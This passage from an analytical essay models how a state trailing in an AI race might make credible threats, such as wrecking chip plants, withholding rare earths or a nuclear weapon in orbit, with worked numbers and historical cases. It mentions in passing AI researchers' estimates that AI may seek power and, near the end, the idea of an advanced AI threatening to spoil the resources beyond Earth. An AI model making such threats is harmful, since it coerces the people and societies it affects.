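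It would do better to change his mind. If he came to believe the risk was 30%, X would fall from 84.4 to 62 and he would stop without any concession. Experts can't give him certainty, but in a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that AI would be seeking power by 2043. Incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face may persuade him more, particularly if the leading state shares the details.

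*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that even a serious accident would not slow the race, because a larger expected disaster still cancels out. This prediction depends on the assumption that a ruler's own haste does not add to the danger. A ruler who learns that it does has a reason to slow down that the model leaves out.

Persuasion would not stop the alarmed ruler, because he prefers to race at either level of risk. But it would make his plan a threat in the full sense, because he would now know what he was threatening. The amount needed to stop him would also fall from 42.9 to 37.6.

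### If the leading state speeds up

The leading state might respond to the threat by cutting its own safety work. The top team does this in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, and in *Safety Not Guaranteed* the leading state sometimes takes more risk to finish before its rival causes a disaster. Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy lead would let the United States use some of that time for safety work. If the trailing state cuts corners and shrinks a six-month lead to two months, the leader loses most of that time.

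When the trailing state calls attention to its own recklessness, it makes this response more tempting. It raises what *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls the "saviour premium", the extra value of coming first for a state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose the leading state thinks its own AI has a 90% chance of being safe and the trailing state's AI has a 50% chance. If the leading state would lose 100 in a disaster, finishing first is worth an extra 40. If it would lose 1,000, the premium is 400.

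Suppose speeding up would give the leading state a 60% chance of winning, a 35% chance of catastrophe and a 5% chance of losing to its rival. Speeding up would be worth about 61 to its president, compared with 47.5 for continuing carefully. He would still rather concede, which is worth 70 to him. But if he doubts that inspectors could catch a cheating rival, conceding might be worth only 55, and he would speed up. The reckless race would be worth only about 16 to the alarmed ruler, less than the 19 he would have had by accepting defeat without making any threat.

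## Threatening to wreck shared resources

A trailing state could also threaten to destroy or withhold something both sides need, such as chip factories, critical minerals, undersea cables or satellite orbits. Most such threats, if carried out, would do far less harm than a nuclear war, and a ruler can often carry out part of one and wait for the other side to respond.

In 1959 the political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished denial, which keeps a rival from getting what it wants, from punishment, which only makes the rival suffer. Wrecking a resource is denial if the loss slows the leading state's AI, and punishment if it doesn't. Let c be the harm that the trailing state's ruler does to himself by wrecking the resource, and b the value to him of the delay. Then

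X = L − c + b,

and he prefers wrecking to losing whenever b exceeds c.

The alarmed ruler puts both d and u at 0.9, so his L is 19. Suppose a delay would give him time to hide his missiles better, which cuts d to 0.8. Losing would then be worth 28 to him, so b is 9. If c is 5, X is 23, which is more than L, so the threat is believable. For the sceptic, whose u is 0.4, the same delay is worth only 4, which is less than c, so he would rather accept defeat. The delay can help the alarmed ruler even if it slows his own AI as much as his rival's, because he needs the time to protect his nuclear forces.

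When the threat is pure punishment, b is 0, so X is always below L. A ruler would then carry out the threat only from spite, to protect his reputation, or because he had lost control of the people able to do the damage. A reputation for carrying out threats isn't worth much to a ruler who expects to lose power soon.

### Taiwan's chip factories

The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the chips that American companies use for AI. In *Broken Nest*, McKinney and Harris (2021) proposed threatening to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded Taiwan. Chinese factories made only 6% of the chips China used in 2020, so losing TSMC would cripple China's high-tech industries in the middle of a war. McKinney and Harris call this deterrence by punishment because they accept that China could probably conquer the island anyway.

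They see credibility as the main difficulty, because Taiwan would be wrecking its own most important industry. They suggest an automatic mechanism that would act once an invasion was confirmed, public statements by Taiwan's leaders, and plans to evacuate the engineers. The evacuation would also lower c, since the engineers could work elsewhere. Their precedent is Sweden, which threatened during the Second World War to wreck the iron mines that German industry depended on. Germany never invaded, but it also had a good reason not to, since Sweden was selling it the ore.

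McKinney and Harris would combine the threat with a renewed assurance from Washington that it does not support independence for Taiwan, so that China would not lose the island for good by holding back.

*Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?*, published in The National Interest, objects that destroying Taiwan's chip plants would weaken its defence, because its own missiles need advanced chips. It also argues that a costly signal isn't necessarily an effective one, and favours an embargo on chips for China instead. An embargo would be less costly to carry out, and governments could lift it. But China might capture the plants intact, although they would be hard to run without foreign equipment and expertise.

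Elbridge Colby, later nominated as the Pentagon's head of policy, also favoured destroying the plants, and Tom's Hardware reports that he did not want to leave the job to Taiwan. Taking the decision away from Taiwan makes the threat more believable, because the United States would lose less than Taiwan would. But Taiwan's defence minister said in 2023 that his forces would not tolerate anyone else bombing the plants.

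In an AI race, China could make the same threat against the United States as a form of denial. The leading state would keep the chips it already had, so the loss would slow its next generation of AI more than a project already under way. American export controls keep many of TSMC's best chips from Chinese developers, which reduces what China would lose if the plants were destroyed. Letting Nvidia sell China better chips increases that loss. However, an attack on Taiwan could start a war with the United States, which would probably be much worse for China than losing the chips.

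### Kuwait's oil wells

A ruler finds it easier to wreck something he is about to lose anyway. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and in September it threatened to strike oil fields across the region if sanctions strangled the country. Its troops also placed explosives on Kuwaiti wells. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein in a letter that Iraq would pay a terrible price if it destroyed Kuwait's oil installations. An American-led coalition then attacked, and the Iraqis set fire to more than 600 wells, most of them shortly before fleeing Kuwait in late February. Firefighters put out the last fire in November.

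Both threats failed. The coalition had little reason to fear losing Kuwait's oil, because the world had done without it since August and other producers, mainly Saudi Arabia, had made up most of the loss. Saddam was about to lose the wells anyway, so he had little reason to spare them, and his c in the formula was close to zero. The smoke may also have hidden some Iraqi troops from aircraft, which would make b slightly positive.

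The United Nations made Iraq compensate the victims of its invasion of Kuwait. Iraq finished paying the roughly $52 billion in 2022. The largest award, $14.7 billion, covered oil that Kuwait could not produce and sell because of the damaged wells. But Saddam had lost power in 2003, so other Iraqis paid much of the compensation.

A trailing state's threat to wreck a shared resource is most believable when its rival is about to take control of it. Even if the rival believes the threat, the trailing state gains nothing if the rival can manage without the resource.

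### China's rare-earth controls

China has had more success with threats to withhold minerals. Rare earths are metals used in strong magnets, among other things. According to The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026), China mined 60% and refined 91% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024.

In December 2024 China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and military equipment. Many saw this as retaliation for American limits on chip technology. After President Trump announced global tariffs in April 2025, China also began to require a licence for each export shipment of seven rare earths. NDTV Profit's *China, US Still To Agree On Rare Earth Deal Weeks After Talks* describes magnet shortages that threatened production of goods ranging from cars to robots.

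China announced much broader controls in October, covering foreign goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value (Tom's Hardware, *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*). Trump threatened a 100% tariff.

Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed on a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea. China suspended the October controls and the minerals ban, while the United States lowered some tariffs, dropped the 100% tariff and suspended a recent extension of its own export restrictions. China kept the April licences, which Semafor's *Trump-Xi trade deal brings rare earths reprieve* (2025) calls one of the country's most valuable negotiating chips.

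The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) says the controls helped make Washington back down. That seems right, but both sides had made threats and both made concessions, so it is hard to tell how much the controls achieved on their own.

China's threat to restrict mineral exports has outlasted the truce's original term. When Trump and Xi met in May 2026, the White House no longer claimed, as it had in 2025, that China would "effectively eliminate" its rare earth controls, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China's rare earth export controls show little sign of easing* (2026). In November, China extended its suspensions of export controls by only two months, into January 2027. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that the extension did not eliminate the controls and that exports to American military users remained banned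 (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026).

American officials also complained that China had not fully kept its side of the truce. A former official told The National that some in the government thought China had "overpromised and underdelivered". Such doubts make conceding less attractive next time.

The dispute now involves AI directly. Days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the United States tightened its rules on Chinese use of advanced AI chips in data centres abroad. According to The Business Times, China said this violated the two presidents' understandings and warned of countermeasures. This is the closest real case to the threats in this section, though China was asking for access to chips rather than a halt to American AI.

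Most of the harm from the 2025 controls fell on manufacturers outside AI, so they were closer to punishment than to denial. The formula implies that China should not have imposed them, since b was small, but it describes a ruler's last move, after which he has nothing left to bargain for. China acted while it could still expect a concession, and it could reverse the controls within weeks if none came.

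### Partial damage, unequal dependence and substitution

A ruler can also choose how much to wreck. These are invented costs and delays for the alarmed ruler.

| What he does | Cost to him (c) | Fall in d | Value of the delay (b) | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts off some supplies | 1 | 0.04 | 3.6 | 21.6 |
| Cuts off all supplies | 5 | 0.10 | 9 | 23 |
| Destroys the resource for good | 30 | 0.20 | 18 | 7 |

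Since L is 19, the ruler would carry out either cut-off but would not destroy the resource. The partial cut-off is also the safest choice if he is unsure of the costs, because it is still worthwhile if it harms him three times as much as he expects. The full cut-off is not worthwhile if the harm is double what he expects.

China's military seems to reason similarly. According to a study by the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force think tank, the Chinese military thinks nuclear threats on Earth lack credibility because they could lead to a larger war, and sees precise attacks in space as more usable (described in The Washington Times, 2024).

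Reversible damage also makes it easier to believe a state's assurance that it will end the harm if its rival complies. A state that has stopped issuing export licences can start again as soon as the rival complies, and stop again if the rival cheats. If it had destroyed a factory instead, it could not undo the damage in return for compliance.

Partial damage frightens the target less. If the leading state would gain 10 by pressing on without a partial cut-off and lose 5 by pressing on with one, it should concede only if it is at least 67% sure of the cut-off. A trailing state can reduce this problem by starting the cut-off before it makes its demand. The leading state then knows the threat is real and has to guess only how long the cut-off will last.

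A threat to wreck a shared resource is more believable if the trailing state needs the resource less than its rival does, because c is then low. The harm to the rival is also large, so it takes less belief in the threat to make the rival give in. Undersea cables would give a trailing state little leverage over AI, because ships can usually repair a cut cable within weeks and a training run doesn't need to send data across an ocean.

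A target can become less dependent over time. In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguish a state's sensitivity (how much a cut-off hurts before the state adapts) from its vulnerability (how much the cut-off still hurts afterwards). During a dispute in 2010, Chinese rare-earth shipments to Japan largely stopped. Japan then paid for new mines abroad, built up stocks and found ways to use less. Over the next decade, China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from about 90% to about 60%.

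The United States is trying something similar through minerals deals with Australia and several Asian countries, but Semafor notes that the new supplies will take years to arrive. TSMC has also begun making advanced chips in Arizona. If new suppliers halved the delay a full cut-off would cause, b would fall from 9 to 4.5, below the cost of 5, and the alarmed ruler's threat would no longer be believable.

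Each use of the threat also gives the target another reason to find substitutes. A trailing state that expects its leverage to disappear may prefer to use it early, perhaps before it knows whether its rival is close to superintelligence.

### A nuclear weapon in orbit

Orbits are much harder to replace than minerals. In February 2024, the White House confirmed that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon. In May, Mallory Stewart, a US assistant secretary of state, explained in CSIS's *The Nuclear Option* (2024) that the concern was a nuclear weapon in space. The weapon was not yet in orbit and could not attack people on the ground, but a detonation could make low Earth orbit unusable for a time. The United States and Japan had proposed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the treaty ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. Thirteen members voted for it, China abstained and Russia vetoed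 it.

In November 2026 German media reported that a nuclear-armed satellite called Sputnik-S had stood fully built near Moscow for several years and that Russia could launch it within 60 days. Lewis (2026) urges caution in *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December*. The reports say both that Russia "could" launch the satellite and that it "apparently plans" to, and they don't say how confident the intelligence agencies were. The Kremlin dismissed the story, and IBTimes UK's *Russia's Reported Nuclear Space Weapon Could Threaten Gps* (2026) notes that nobody has independently confirmed it.

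The harm would be widely shared. General Stephen Whiting, head of US Space Command, has warned that about a third of all satellites in low orbit could fail within hours or days, according to The News International's *NATO warns Russia could launch nuclear-armed satellite as early as December*. Bleddyn Bowen, a space researcher at Durham University, points out that Russia would lose useful satellites of its own.

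But Russia has far fewer satellites to lose than the United States. Payload reports that the Atlantic Council found Russia may be more willing to accept damage to itself in orbit for strategic gain. The Space Force Journal makes the same point about North Korea, which would suffer little from such an attack. China has much more in orbit, and Russia can't easily risk angering it. The Atlantic Council therefore suggests that reassuring Chinese and Indian leaders could help dissuade Russia.

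Wrecking low orbit might be a form of denial, because the finished AI would need satellite images to find the trailing state's mobile missiles and would be less dangerous without them. It would hardly slow AI training, since the data centres are on the ground. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) concludes that Moscow has long invested in anti-satellite weapons to keep its nuclear deterrent credible, and that it sees destroying American satellites as part of the opening of a nuclear war. A nuclear weapon could also disable large satellite networks that would be barely affected by the loss of a few satellites.

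If losing the use of low orbit cut the alarmed ruler's d from 0.9 to 0.7, b would be 18, and he could accept a fairly large c. But d would barely fall if the AI could also find submarines or disable command networks. The leading state might also mistake the sudden loss of its satellites for the start of a nuclear attack.

The best evidence that Americans would believe such a threat comes from two war games in May 2025, in which former officials and people from the satellite industry tested draft plans. In one scenario, Russia announced that it had a nuclear weapon in orbit and threatened to destroy US satellites unless the United States met its demands. The participants judged the threat credible and found that the United States "appears to lack response options", according to Military Times' *US ‘not prepared’ to respond to nuclear attacks in space, report says* (2026). These findings are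 better evidence of American fears than of what a Russian ruler would do.

The real Russia has made no such threat. It denies that the weapon exists, so it can't openly demand anything in return for not using it. It would also have to keep control of the weapon for years. Cosmos 2553, a satellite launched in 2022 that the United States links to the programme, has been tumbling since late 2024, and Payload's *Tumbling Russian Sat Highlights Counterspace Threat* takes the tumbling as a sign that the satellite no longer works. A weapon in the same condition would endanger everyone's satellites without giving Russia any leverage.

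### Resources for the very long run

Some philosophers and AI researchers worry about threats against a much larger shared resource, the matter and energy beyond Earth, which is nearly all that humanity could ever use. A state or an AI able to reach it might threaten to spoil it for everyone. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss such value-destroying threats in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) as one way bargaining over the far future could go wrong.

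This literature has no historical cases to study, so it relies on theory. Jesse Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) treats credibility as a central question. A threat to spoil distant resources is normally hard to believe, because carrying it out would only punish the other side. But advanced AI systems might be able to commit themselves in ways that governments can't, for instance if others could read their code and see what they would do.

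Targets could use the same ability to commit to ignoring threats. *The Commitment Races Problem* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the danger that each side will rush to commit first, before it knows what the other has decided, and then be unable to back down.
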